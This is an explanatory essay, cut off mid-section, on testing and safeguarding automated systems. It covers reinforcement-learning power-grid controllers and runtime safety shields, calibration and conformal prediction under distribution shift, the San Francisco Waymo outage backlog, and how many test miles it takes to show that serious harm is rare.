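Power grids lack an easy fallback, a safe behaviour for when a system can't continue normally. Traffic signals can switch to flashing, and drivers can still cross with care, but a grid operator who disconnects overloaded equipment may also cut power to a hospital.

### How losing one line can cause a blackout

Grid operators can't send electricity from a chosen power station to a chosen city. It spreads across all the connected lines according to their resistance, and it heats them. Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation*, explain that an overheated line sags and can discharge to the ground, which they give as the cause of the 2003 blackout in North America. Each line therefore has a thermal limit, and its loading is the share of that limit in use:

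ρ = power flowing through the line / the line's thermal limit

Suppose a district needs 240 megawatts and gets it through three identical lines, each of which can safely carry 100. Each line carries 80 megawatts, a loading of 0.8. If lightning cuts one line, the other two must carry 120 megawatts each, so their loading rises to 1.2. Heating grows with the square of the current, so each line now produces 44% more heat than it would at its limit. If nobody reduces their load in time, these lines disconnect too and the district loses power. This is a cascading failure, in which the loss of one line overloads the others.

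Operators guard against cascades with the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after losing any one component. In the example, no line is overloaded before the lightning, but the district already breaks this rule. To satisfy it, the three lines could carry at most 200 megawatts in total, a loading of 0.67 each.

Kelly and colleagues list the operators' remedies from cheapest to most expensive: switching lines in or out, rearranging the connections inside a substation, changing how much each power station produces, and cutting off customers. Switching and rearranging cost very little, but operators can't simulate all the possible arrangements in time, so they mostly rely on experience. Researchers hope learned controllers can find useful arrangements that people overlook.

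### A contest in running a grid

In 2019 the French grid operator RTE launched a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network. The later contests use Grid2Op, RTE's open-source simulator, in which each step represents five minutes. A controller receives the line loadings, power station output, demand and current arrangement of the grid, according to the survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025). By default, the controller may change one line and one substation per step. Some contests also let it adjust power stations and batteries.

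A line that stays overloaded for three steps disconnects automatically, and the controller can't reconnect it for at least 50 minutes. The run fails if any customer or power station is cut off. The grids grew from 14 substations to 118, and in 2020 the organisers added an opponent that cuts lines without warning. It picks lines more or less at random rather than searching for the worst case. The simulator keeps voltage in range and balances supply with demand, so controllers handle only one of the three constraints real operators face.

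Scores run from −100 for an immediate blackout to 100 for surviving every scenario at the lowest cost. A controller that never acts scores 0, and one that survives everything without saving any money scores 80.

Even the 36-substation grid offers 66,918 ways to rearrange a substation, so contestants often cut the list to between 200 and 2,000 beforehand. Most controllers also do nothing until a line's loading passes a threshold, which averages about 0.93, and many simulate their best options before choosing one. A "learned" entry therefore usually combines a trained network, hand-written rules and simulation.

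### What the scores don't show

A controller's good score may owe little to learning. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues, 2023) compared a learned controller with a rule-based one that simulated the available actions and picked the best. Over 24 contest weeks with 30 random seeds, the learned controller averaged 49.1 and the rule-based one 48.9. That difference could easily be due to chance, although the learned controller was faster. An earlier version of the rule-based controller scored 38.4. It improved when the researchers added actions that keep the grid stable after the loss of a line, and a rule for returning the grid to its original arrangement in calm periods.

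The learned controller completed only four of the 24 weeks in all 30 runs, so a score of 49 doesn't mean that a controller succeeds about half the time. Every controller did worse in the winter weeks. Scores had a standard deviation of about four points between seeds, so a small lead in a single contest run is weak evidence that one controller is better than another. A software update can also change the results. The controller that came second in one 2020 contest did poorly with all 30 seeds on a newer version of the simulator.

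In *Fault Detection for Agents on Power Grid Topology Optimization*, Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) ran three controllers ten times each on every one of 1,662 simulated weeks and examined the 39,635 runs that failed. A controller that never acted failed in 99% of its runs, and the two learned controllers failed in about 70%. The weeks came from the contest's training scenarios, so an unfamiliar grid did not cause these failures.

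In 4,057 of the failures, the opponent had cut one particular line. The remaining lines in that area then overloaded and failed within three steps, whatever the controller did. A real operator could have disconnected some customers to save the rest, but the simulator didn't allow this. These failures show that the simulated grid itself broke the N-1 rule, so they can't be used to compare controllers.

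Van der Sar and colleagues tested controllers on the 14-substation grid with and without an opponent. Each run lasted up to about four weeks. The greedy controller in the table simulates every action on its list and picks the one with the lowest peak loading at the next step.

| Controller | Runs completed, no attacks | Time survived, no attacks | Time survived, with attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
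| Never acts | 0% | 20.9% | 1.9% |
| Greedy | 100% | 100% | 9.0% |
| Learned without attacks | 78.6% | 87.3% | 4.7% |
| Learned with attacks | 35.4% | 57.9% | 5.7% |

No controller completed any run with attacks. Training with attacks only slightly improved performance under attack, and it greatly reduced performance when there were no attacks. Van der Sar and colleagues suspect that the attacks were too harsh, since earlier research had found that losing certain lines leaves this kind of grid almost inoperable. To test controllers fairly, researchers would first need to establish which outages a controller could survive at all.

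The best design also depended on whether the test included attacks. Learned controllers limited to nine actions, which experts had chosen for robustness, did worse than those with longer lists of actions in runs without attacks, but better in runs with attacks. A developer who chose a design by its score without attacks would have rejected the one that performed best during outages.

Results on a small grid don't necessarily carry over to a large one either. In *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) used a neural network to predict which actions would reduce overloads, and tested their controller on five unseen weeks per grid. It survived all 2,017 steps on the 14-substation grid and an average of 1,774 on the 36-substation grid. On the 118-substation grid, which also had an opponent, it survived 435 steps, or about a day and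 a half. A version of the 2023 contest winner lasted 718 steps there, but its designers had tailored it to that grid, and using it elsewhere would require rebuilding its list of actions. Dogoulis and Cordy also limited their controller to one action per step where the rules allowed several, which explains part of the gap.

### Checking each action before it takes effect

A shield is a separate check that blocks or replaces a proposed action predicted to break a safety limit. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, added one to a learned grid controller. At every step:

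1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The shield simulates the grid one step ahead with that action and predicts the loading of every line.
3. If the highest predicted loading is at most 1, the action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, the shield looks through a short list of alternatives that pass the same check and picks the one that changes the fewest settings compared with the proposal.

Malik tested the shield with a "flat" policy, which chooses switching actions directly, and with a two-level policy, which first chooses a goal for the grid's arrangement. Both trained on the 14-substation grid. In the outage tests, Malik forced one line out of service. Each run lasted at most 200 steps.

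| Test | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Actions blocked per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal operation | Flat, no shield | 164 | 0.92 | |
| Normal operation | Flat, shield | 188 | 0.89 | |
| Normal operation | Random choices, shield | 102 | 0.96 | |
| Line outage | Flat, no shield | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Line outage | Flat, shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Line outage | Two-level, shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
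| Larger grid | Flat, no shield | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Larger grid | Shield only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Larger grid | Two-level, no shield | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Larger grid | Two-level, shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

The outage test is the best evidence for Malik's design. The shield tripled the flat policy's survival time, and the two-level policy with a shield lasted the full 200 steps in all 20 runs. But the shield blocked an average of only one action per four of those runs, so the two-level policy was probably the main reason they lasted. Malik didn't report how that policy performs in an outage without a shield.

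Twenty runs are also a small test of a rule that covers the loss of any component. If Malik picked the lines at random, 20 runs would cover only about 13 of the grid's 20 lines. A controller that fails in one run out of ten would still have a 12% chance of passing all 20.

The tests did not include a controller that never acts, so the results for normal operation are hard to interpret. On the same grid, van der Sar and colleagues' inactive controller survived about 1,700 steps on average, or nearly six days. Malik's runs stopped after less than 17 hours, so a controller that did nothing would probably have survived most of them, yet the flat policy averaged only 164 steps, or about 14 hours. According to the study's appendix, the controllers could only disconnect a line or do nothing, and disconnecting lines usually weakens a grid. Much of the shield's benefit in normal operation may have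 come from preventing a poor policy from doing harm.

On the larger grid, which the policies had not trained on, every controller survived all 200 steps. The flat policy had no shield, yet its peak loading was almost the same as the full system's, so this test provides little evidence that either the shield or the two-level design helped. The test also apparently used only five runs per controller, and a controller that fails in one run out of ten would survive all five 59% of the time. The study describes the grid inconsistently, with 59 lines in one place and 118 buses (connection points) in another. Van der Sar and colleagues say the contest grid of that name has 36 substations.

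### What a shield can guarantee

Malik argues that the shield makes safety "independent of policy quality or training distribution". This is true of the check itself, which uses a simulation of the grid and no training data. The shield's calculations are no less accurate when the policy has never encountered a winter peak.

But the results don't support the claim about policy quality. In normal operation with a shield, random choices lasted 102 steps and the trained flat policy lasted 188. After an outage, the shielded flat policy still reached an average peak loading of 1.14, well above the limit the shield was supposed to enforce.

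A likely reason is that an outage can overload lines before the controller acts, and there may be no single action that brings them all back below the limit. The shield then has no acceptable replacement. The appendix describes a simpler version, with a limit of 0.98, in which the shield always replaces a rejected action with doing nothing. Doing nothing is safe only if the grid will recover or stay stable by itself, which it may not do after an outage.

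The check also ignores whatever might go wrong during the next step. Malik writes the grid's next state as

next state = f(current state, action, disturbance)

where a disturbance could be a change in demand or a line failure. The shield's prediction leaves the disturbance out. In the example of the district with three lines, it would accept a loading of 0.8 on each, although one lightning strike would then overload the other two. It enforces the limits for an intact grid, but not the N-1 rule.

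A stricter shield could repeat the simulation with each line removed in turn and accept the action only if no line's loading exceeds 1 in any of these cases. On a grid with 59 lines, this would take 60 simulations per action instead of one. In 2023, Lehna and colleagues used a search of this kind to choose 300 robust actions in advance, and warned that it takes a lot of computation.

Any such check depends on its model of the grid. In Malik's tests, the same simulator generated the shield's predictions and stood in for the real grid, so the tests could hardly reveal errors in the model. Grid2Op's predictions are imperfect because they rely on forecasts of supply and demand, but they use the same physics as the simulated grid. On a real grid, the model might also have a wrong thermal limit or an outdated switch position. Malik acknowledges that real use would require a fast and reliable model.

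A controller that looks only one step ahead can also choose an action that keeps every line within its limit for five minutes but leaves the grid badly arranged for the evening peak. It may not be able to reverse the action immediately, because a substation needs a waiting period between changes.

Some shields account for effects further ahead. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that calculates the risk of every action in every state before training begins, then hides actions whose risk exceeds a threshold, such as 1% or 0.1%. It can also assume that an adversary always makes the most harmful move. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) describes a shield that simulates several steps to choose among safe actions, because a random safe action or a fixed fallback can lead to poor results later.

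Both studies used boards of squares small enough for a program to list every position. A power grid has far too many possible states for that. Even a complete calculation would guarantee safety only against events that the model includes.

### When demand changes

Grid operators usually learn of a line outage at once, but a change in demand can be harder to notice. Forecasting models learn how electricity use varies with the hour, weekday and weather. When governments closed offices and schools in 2020, demand on a cold Monday morning no longer matched demand on similar mornings in the training data, which is an example of concept shift.

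A shield that depends on the forecast will share its errors. If the forecast loading is 0.97 and the actual flow is 6% higher, the true loading is 1.03, and the shield has allowed an overload.

A forecast can be accurate for the whole grid and still miss a change that makes one district unsafe. Suppose the district with three lines used to need 180 megawatts, so each line carried 60. If one line failed, the other two would carry 90 each, which is within the limit. A new data centre then adds 60 megawatts that the forecast missed. In a grid with a total demand of 6,000 megawatts, that is an error of only 1%, but the district now needs 240 megawatts. Losing a line would leave the other two carrying 120 each, which is over the limit, so the district no longer satisfies the N-1 rule. A one-step shield would not intervene, because no line is overloaded yet.

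Controllers can also fail when demand falls. In a 2024 study of failures, Lehna and colleagues put 23% of cases in a group in which demand had typically fallen since the start of the run. They attribute these failures to local imbalances, since supply and demand must match across the grid as a whole. The grouping doesn't prove that low demand caused the failures, but it is a reason to test periods of unusually low demand as well as peaks.

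One part of the second 2020 contest used a larger grid and raised the share of renewable power from 10% to 30%, and another introduced the opponent. Earlier controllers could solve neither part, so contestants had to develop new ones, according to Lehna and colleagues' 2023 study. The power supply on real grids is changing in similar ways. Van der Sar and colleagues cite a projection that Dutch energy consumption will grow by 30% between 2024 and 2033, while the share of controllable power sources falls by about 40%. A controller trained on today's records could face quite different conditions within a decade.

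None of these experiments changes only the demand. A developer could test this by keeping the grid the same, adding a constant load at one substation after another, and checking each time how the controller performs and whether the grid still meets the N-1 rule.

### How grid operators use these tools

Grid operators describe these tools mainly as decision aids for staff. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, says that machine learning can give control room staff real-time insights and recommendations to help them decide faster. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a tool at the Dutch operator TenneT that recommends switching actions to prevent overloads later the same day or the next. Staff therefore have time to check a recommendation before acting on it.

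Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, compared tools that look for better grid arrangements and found none that handled thermal, voltage and stability limits automatically, accurately and at scale. A handful of grid operators were in early but promising stages of using machine learning for this. We can't tell from contest results whether a controller is ready for such work, because the simulator handles voltage in the contests.

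People can catch a bad recommendation only if they can tell why it is bad. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) argues that human operators must be able to audit a learned controller's recommendations. Operators also need enough time to do so. Protective equipment disconnects lines automatically within milliseconds, and the single-line failures in Lehna and colleagues' 2024 study led to a collapse in less than 15 minutes.

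An early warning of failure would help, and in the same study the researchers trained a model to predict whether a run was about to fail. It distinguished failing runs from surviving ones with 87% accuracy, but 25 minutes before a failure, its predicted probability of survival still averaged 38%. Half of the cases in its data were failures, whereas almost every 25-minute period on a real grid ends safely. A similar rate of false alarms there would mean that most warnings were false.

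## Whether a system can tell that conditions are unfamiliar

A car that recognised unfamiliar conditions could slow down or ask a person for help before it made a mistake, even if nobody had tested it in those conditions. Reliable warnings would therefore make up for some of the gaps in test data. They would have to come when the system is likely to be wrong and seldom at other times, and the car would have to respond to them safely.

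### Two reasons for doubt

Some uncertainty, called aleatoric uncertainty, comes from noise in the world. Suppose half the people who stand at the kerb looking at their phones step into the road. More recordings would make that estimate more precise, but they wouldn't show what a particular person will do. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more data can reduce it. For example, a model that has never processed images of people on stilts has little basis for predicting where they will go.

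The car should leave room for the man with the phone no matter how much data the developer collects. The developer should collect more data about people on stilts, and until then the car should not rely on the model's prediction for them. A probability of 50% could describe either situation, so the number alone doesn't show which response is right.

The model may also be confident about a kind of input it was never trained on. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then gave them images that weren't digits. Most of the methods they tested still produced confident answers.

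### Calibration on familiar and unfamiliar data

A change in conditions can worsen a model's calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy. In the invented example below, a detector processes 1,000 images of familiar streets and 1,000 of snowy ones, and its confidence scores have the same distribution in both sets.

| Stated confidence | Images in each set | Correct on familiar streets | Correct in snow |
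| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 100 | 61% | 45% |
| 80% | 200 | 79% | 60% |
| 95% | 700 | 95% | 75% |

A common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of images in each group:

ECE = Σ (share of images in the group) × | accuracy − confidence |

The detector's expected calibration error is 0.3 percentage points on familiar streets and 19.5 in snow. Among images where the detector is 95% confident, it makes 35 errors on familiar streets and 175 in snow, and its output does not indicate the difference.

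A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a detector's confidence scores are useful. This detector is right on 88.4% of the familiar images. If it assigned 88.4% confidence to each one, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would no longer separate easy images from hard ones.

Developers often correct calibration after training by temperature scaling. A network gives each possible answer a raw score, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling divides the scores by a constant T first:

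probabilities = softmax(scores / T)

If "pedestrian" scores 4 points more than "no pedestrian", its probability is 98% with T = 1 and 88% with T = 2, but the model's answer is the same. Developers choose the T that best fits held-out data, which usually come from familiar conditions. Suppose the scores in snow are still 4 points apart but the detector is right only 70% of the time. T would have to be about 4.7 for the probability to match, and the developer couldn't calculate this without labelled images taken in snow.

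Ovadia and colleagues tested temperature scaling on photographs with 16 types of distortion at five intensities. It worked well for mild distortions, but calibration error rose considerably as the distortions became stronger. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found the same problem with satellite images. Under heavy cloud, one model's ECE was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent image-model designs with three older ones and found that the recent ones were underconfident on ordinary test images. When images differed from the training data, confidence rose relative to accuracy in both groups. This made the older models more overconfident but partly cancelled the newer models' underconfidence. On a new set of photographs collected to match the original test, expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 0.022 to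 0.037 for the newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

Correcting the newer models' confidence on familiar data removes this accidental safety margin. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of one such model, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016 on ordinary images, but raised the ECE of another, EVA, by 0.034 under the most severe distortions. Results on ordinary images alone would not show this harm.

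In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as new hospitals, scanners and places, to look for remedies for poor calibration. Models first trained on very large image collections were consistently better calibrated. For single models, the most effective remedy was to add a few unrelated images to the data used for calibration. However, remedies that improved calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar data, so a developer who chose a remedy by its ordinary test results might reject the one that works best after a shift.

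### Asking several models

An ensemble is a group of models whose predictions the system averages. Developers usually train the models on the same data with different random seeds. D'Amour and colleagues found that such models could score alike on ordinary images but differ on distorted ones. The system treats these differences as a sign that the training data didn't determine the answer.

For a yes-or-no question, disagreement separates the two kinds of uncertainty. If model i gives the probability pᵢ and the average is p̄, then

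p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right estimates the noise in the world, and the variance measures how much the models disagree. Suppose five models all give a 50% chance that someone will step out. The total is 0.25, and all of it comes from the noise term. If they instead give 10%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 90%, the average and the total stay the same, but about half of the total (0.128) now comes from disagreement.

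Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles were the best calibrated of the methods they compared under stronger distortions, and that five models provided most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network didn't help in the same way, so extra computing power alone doesn't explain the result. Roschewitz and colleagues also found that ensembles improved calibration on both familiar and shifted data. But every model in an ensemble is trained on the same recordings. If all of them rely on crossing stripes to detect pedestrians, they may all classify a road without stripes as empty.

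### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any model's forecast into a range that has a stated chance of containing the true value. Suppose a grid operator wants a range for tomorrow's peak demand in one district that will be right at least 90% of the time:

1. The operator sets aside 99 past days that the model didn't train on. These are the calibration set.
2. For each day, the operator calculates the error, which is the distance between the forecast and the actual demand.
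3. The operator sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose it is 16.5 megawatts.
4. If tomorrow's forecast is 180 megawatts, the range is 180 ± 16.5, or 163.5 to 196.5.

For n calibration days and a permitted miss rate α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The extra 1 makes the quantile slightly larger than the ordinary one and accounts for the new day. The guarantee is

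P(actual value falls within the range) ≥ 1 − α

If tomorrow is like the other 99 days, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 10% chance of being among the ten largest. This guarantee holds even for a poor model, though its range is wider.

"Like the other days" here means that the days are exchangeable, i.e. every ordering of them is equally probable. Days drawn at random from one unchanging mix meet this condition. Real electricity demand often doesn't, because one hot day tends to follow another and the city's usage changes over the years.

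The guarantee is also an average over all situations. A range could contain the true value on 92% of ordinary days and only 52% of stormy ones. If one day in 20 is stormy, the overall coverage is still the guaranteed 90% (0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 52%).

To illustrate how a shift breaks the guarantee, suppose the forecast errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 megawatts. The range of ±16.5 megawatts then covers 90% of days. If new electric bus chargers add 15 megawatts that the model doesn't account for, coverage falls to 56%, and nearly all the misses are days when demand is above the range.

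The district with three power lines could safely use 200 megawatts even if one line failed. At a forecast of 180 megawatts, the chance that demand would exceed this limit was about 2% before the chargers arrived and 31% afterwards, but the upper end of the calculated range was still 196.5 megawatts.

### What the repaired versions can promise

A weighted version of conformal prediction corrects for covariate shift by weighting calibration errors in the same way as test scores, by live frequency divided by test frequency. The operator adds up the weights, starting with the weight of the smallest error, until they reach 90% of the total, which includes the weight of the new day.

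This version needs accurate weights and a stable relation between inputs and outcomes. The bus chargers break the second condition, since the same weather and weekday now produce higher demand. Rare conditions cause a different problem. If a snowy day has a weight of 20 and the 99 calibration days have a total weight of 99, the snowy day makes up 17% of the combined weight. The calibration errors make up only 83% and can never reach 90%, so the range becomes infinitely wide. This correctly reflects the lack of data, but it gives the operator no usable limit.

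An adaptive version needs no weights. It adjusts the permitted miss rate after every outcome:

α(next) = α(now) + γ × (0.1 − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the actual value fell outside the last range and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With γ = 0.05, a miss lowers α from 0.10 to 0.055, so the next range is wider. Each success raises α by 0.005.

Over many forecasts, the miss rate must be close to 10%. If it stayed above 10%, α would fall to zero, the range would become infinite and the misses would stop. If it stayed below 10%, α would keep rising and the range would shrink until it missed. With these settings, the miss rate over 1,000 forecasts will be within 1.9 percentage points of 10%, however demand changes.

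But this long-run average does not guarantee coverage at any particular time. An hourly forecast could miss at six and seven every evening and still have 92% coverage, even if those are the only hours when the grid is near its limit. The method also widens the range only after a miss. A grid operator may recover from one bad forecast and learn from it, but a car's first miss could cause a collision.

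### Detecting unfamiliar traffic

Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs unlike those a model was trained on. Hodge and colleagues note that faults in the system itself can produce such inputs. For example, a camera may blur, or a program may send a temperature in Fahrenheit to software that expects Celsius.

De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, developed a detector for models that predict where road users will go. The size of a model's prediction error would be an obvious warning sign, but the car can't measure this error until the future arrives. The researchers therefore test the model on movements that have already happened:

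1. They split each vehicle's recent path, about five seconds long, into two halves.
2. An added network, trained on familiar traffic, predicts the second half from the first.
3. The detector compares the prediction with what the vehicle did and calculates the loss.
4. It then calculates the gradient of this loss, which measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the network's internal values.

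The warning score is the length of that gradient:

S = ‖ ∇ₕ L ‖

L is the loss and h is the input to the added network's last layer. A large S means the network's internal values would need a strong correction to fit the movement. The original prediction model stays unchanged.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. On recordings that included unfamiliar cities and weather, the detector achieved an AUROC of 71.0%, compared with 56.8% for the best earlier method. The loss alone gave only 51%, so the gradient added nearly all the useful information.

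The detector did better in a simple driving simulator, where De Vita and colleagues compared its score one second before each collision with scores from safe drives. Isolation forest, in the table below, is an older method that flags data points that are easy to separate from the rest.

| Task | Gradient detector | Isolation forest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merging | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Roundabout | 95.8% | 91.1% |
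| Intersection | 96.1% | 67.9% |

One second gives a car little time to stop. At a steady 30 miles per hour, it covers 13.4 metres in that time. If it braked hard immediately on a dry road, decelerating at 7 metres per second squared, it would need 12.8 metres to stop. On a wet road, decelerating at 4 metres per second squared, it would still be travelling at about 19 miles per hour after 13.4 metres.

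A third experiment raises more serious doubts about the score. The researchers removed left turns, right turns or fast driving from the training data and tested whether the detector could spot them. It achieved between 70% and 79%, but the unfamiliar movements often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, the reverse of what the method assumes. De Vita and colleagues suspect that training on the reduced data had not settled properly. A detector that flags high scores would pick out the wrong cases here, and a developer without examples of the unfamiliar movement might never find out.

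### Why most alarms can be false

AUROC doesn't measure how many false alarms a detector would raise on the road. If the scores of safe and dangerous drives followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 96.1% could catch 89% of the dangerous drives while falsely flagging 11% of the safe ones. At 71%, it could catch 65% and falsely flag 35%.

Half of De Vita and colleagues' 2,000 test drives ended in a collision, so danger was far more common in the test than it would be in use. The same was true in the test of grid-failure warnings. The table shows a better detector, which catches 95% of dangerous scenes and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones.

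| How common danger is | True alarms per million scenes | False alarms per million scenes | Share of alarms that are true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 scene in 2 | 475,000 | 25,000 | 95% |
| 1 scene in 100 | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 1 scene in 10,000 | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

The detector is equally good in every row. For half of its alarms in the last row to be true, it could flag only about one safe scene in 10,500. Waiting for several consecutive alarms would help, but less than it would if the errors were independent, because successive scenes are nearly identical and tend to produce the same error. Waiting also leaves less time before a possible collision.

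Whether false alarms matter depends on how the car responds to them. Easing off the accelerator causes little disruption, so a car could do it often. Braking hard can cause a rear-end crash, and asking a person for help takes up that person's time.

### When a whole fleet needs help at once

A driverless car's fallback may be to pull over, stop or ask a remote worker for advice. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco tested these fallbacks on hundreds of cars at once.

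Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the local utility's customers in the city. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car may first send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it can go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed.

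Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a more detailed account. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. The company noticed no major problems at dark signals in the first hours. At about 5 pm, the cars began sending far more requests than usual, and cars waited at intersections for answers. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that day, and over 96% of these ended when the car drove on by itself.

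Some later accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure is the number of stops, and one car could stop several times. Waymo told the commission that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes a stalled Waymo that delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and another that blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, because cars that had stopped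 taking passengers could still be standing in the road.

The backlog of requests was probably the main cause of the evening's stops. Waymo named it as the main reason at a city hearing in March 2026, according to KQED. Soon after the event, Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, had told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and that the company lacked the capacity to help so many cars at once.

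But the backlog can't be the only cause. Firefighters found a Waymo blocking traffic when they reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm, more than two hours before requests surged. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks. This could have delayed answers even when workers were free. LightSource quotes a Waymo spokesperson who attributed some of the delays partly to the outage's effect on "local connectivity". Waymo didn't mention phone networks when it later answered the commission about the causes, and it hasn't published figures that would separate the effect of the backlog from that of the network disruption.

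A simple model shows how quickly such a backlog can form. Imagine 800 cars and 20 remote workers, each of whom can answer one request a minute. On a normal day, each car asks for help every two hours. This makes about seven requests a minute, well within the workers' capacity. In a power cut, each moving car asks every ten minutes. A waiting car makes no new requests, so the backlog W stops growing when new requests match the answers:

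(800 − W) / 10 = 20

W is 600, so three quarters of the fleet is standing still and each request takes 30 minutes. Doubling the number of workers would still leave 400 cars waiting for ten minutes each. If each car sent a request only every 50 minutes, the original 20 workers could keep up.

On a normal day, cars ask for help mostly for unrelated reasons, so a large surge of requests is very unlikely. A power cut makes all the cars need help for the same reason. Stopping to ask is safe for a single car if someone answers quickly, and a test of one car at one dark signal would find nothing wrong. When a whole fleet does this, the stopped cars can block the streets that emergency crews need. Waymo wrote that it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

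Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, observes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so remote workers might have needed to free particular cars first. That is hard if the company's system treats every car separately. Smith also argues that safety standards should set a minimum for an acceptable fallback, and that pausing in a live traffic lane should not meet it if a human driver wouldn't pause there.

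Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, and can also mark an area as having a power cut so that cars there request help less often. This should shorten the queue of requests, but it makes safety depend more on each car's decisions in unusual conditions, when its confidence estimates may be least reliable. Waymo would have to show that cars allowed to proceed without requesting help make the right decision often enough.

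San Francisco asked regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and joint exercises to test them. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) describes a letter from the mayor saying that Waymo cars again stopped in traffic lanes and blocked key streets on 4 July 2026, when large crowds came to watch the city's fireworks. An alert designed for dead traffic signals might not detect a problem caused by crowds. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city in November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets.

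## How much testing it takes to show that serious harm is rare

Before December 2025, Waymo's practice of having remote workers confirm dark traffic signals had worked in smaller power cuts. A clean record like this is evidence against frequent failures, but a rare failure could easily not have happened yet. A longer record can rule out rarer failures.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system causes serious harm with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record this long would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

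(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

If a pedestrian detector makes no serious error on a million test images, its true error rate could still be as high as three in a million, by what statisticians call the rule of three. At that rate, a car that processes ten images a second would make a serious error about every nine hours. To support an error rate of one in a billion, the baseline that the National Academies cite for safety-critical systems, the detector would need to process three billion test images without a serious error.

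Even three in a million is too favourable if the images aren't independent. A million images might come from 5,000 video clips of 200 images each, and the detector will tend to get all the images in a clip right or all of them wrong. The test then has closer to 5,000 trials than a million, and errors could occur in up to 0.06% of clips.

### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

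The figure has hardly changed since. The US road safety agency, NHTSA (2026), estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, which gives a figure of 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) puts the rate for the first half of 2026 at 1.02, which gives 294 million. The full-year rate may be higher, as it was in 2025, when the first-half rate was 1.05.

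If one person dies during the test, the fleet needs 431 million miles instead of 272 million, and after two deaths it needs 572 million. A fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving 272 million miles without a death, and one with a tenth of the human rate would have a 74% chance.

### Why a small improvement takes billions of miles

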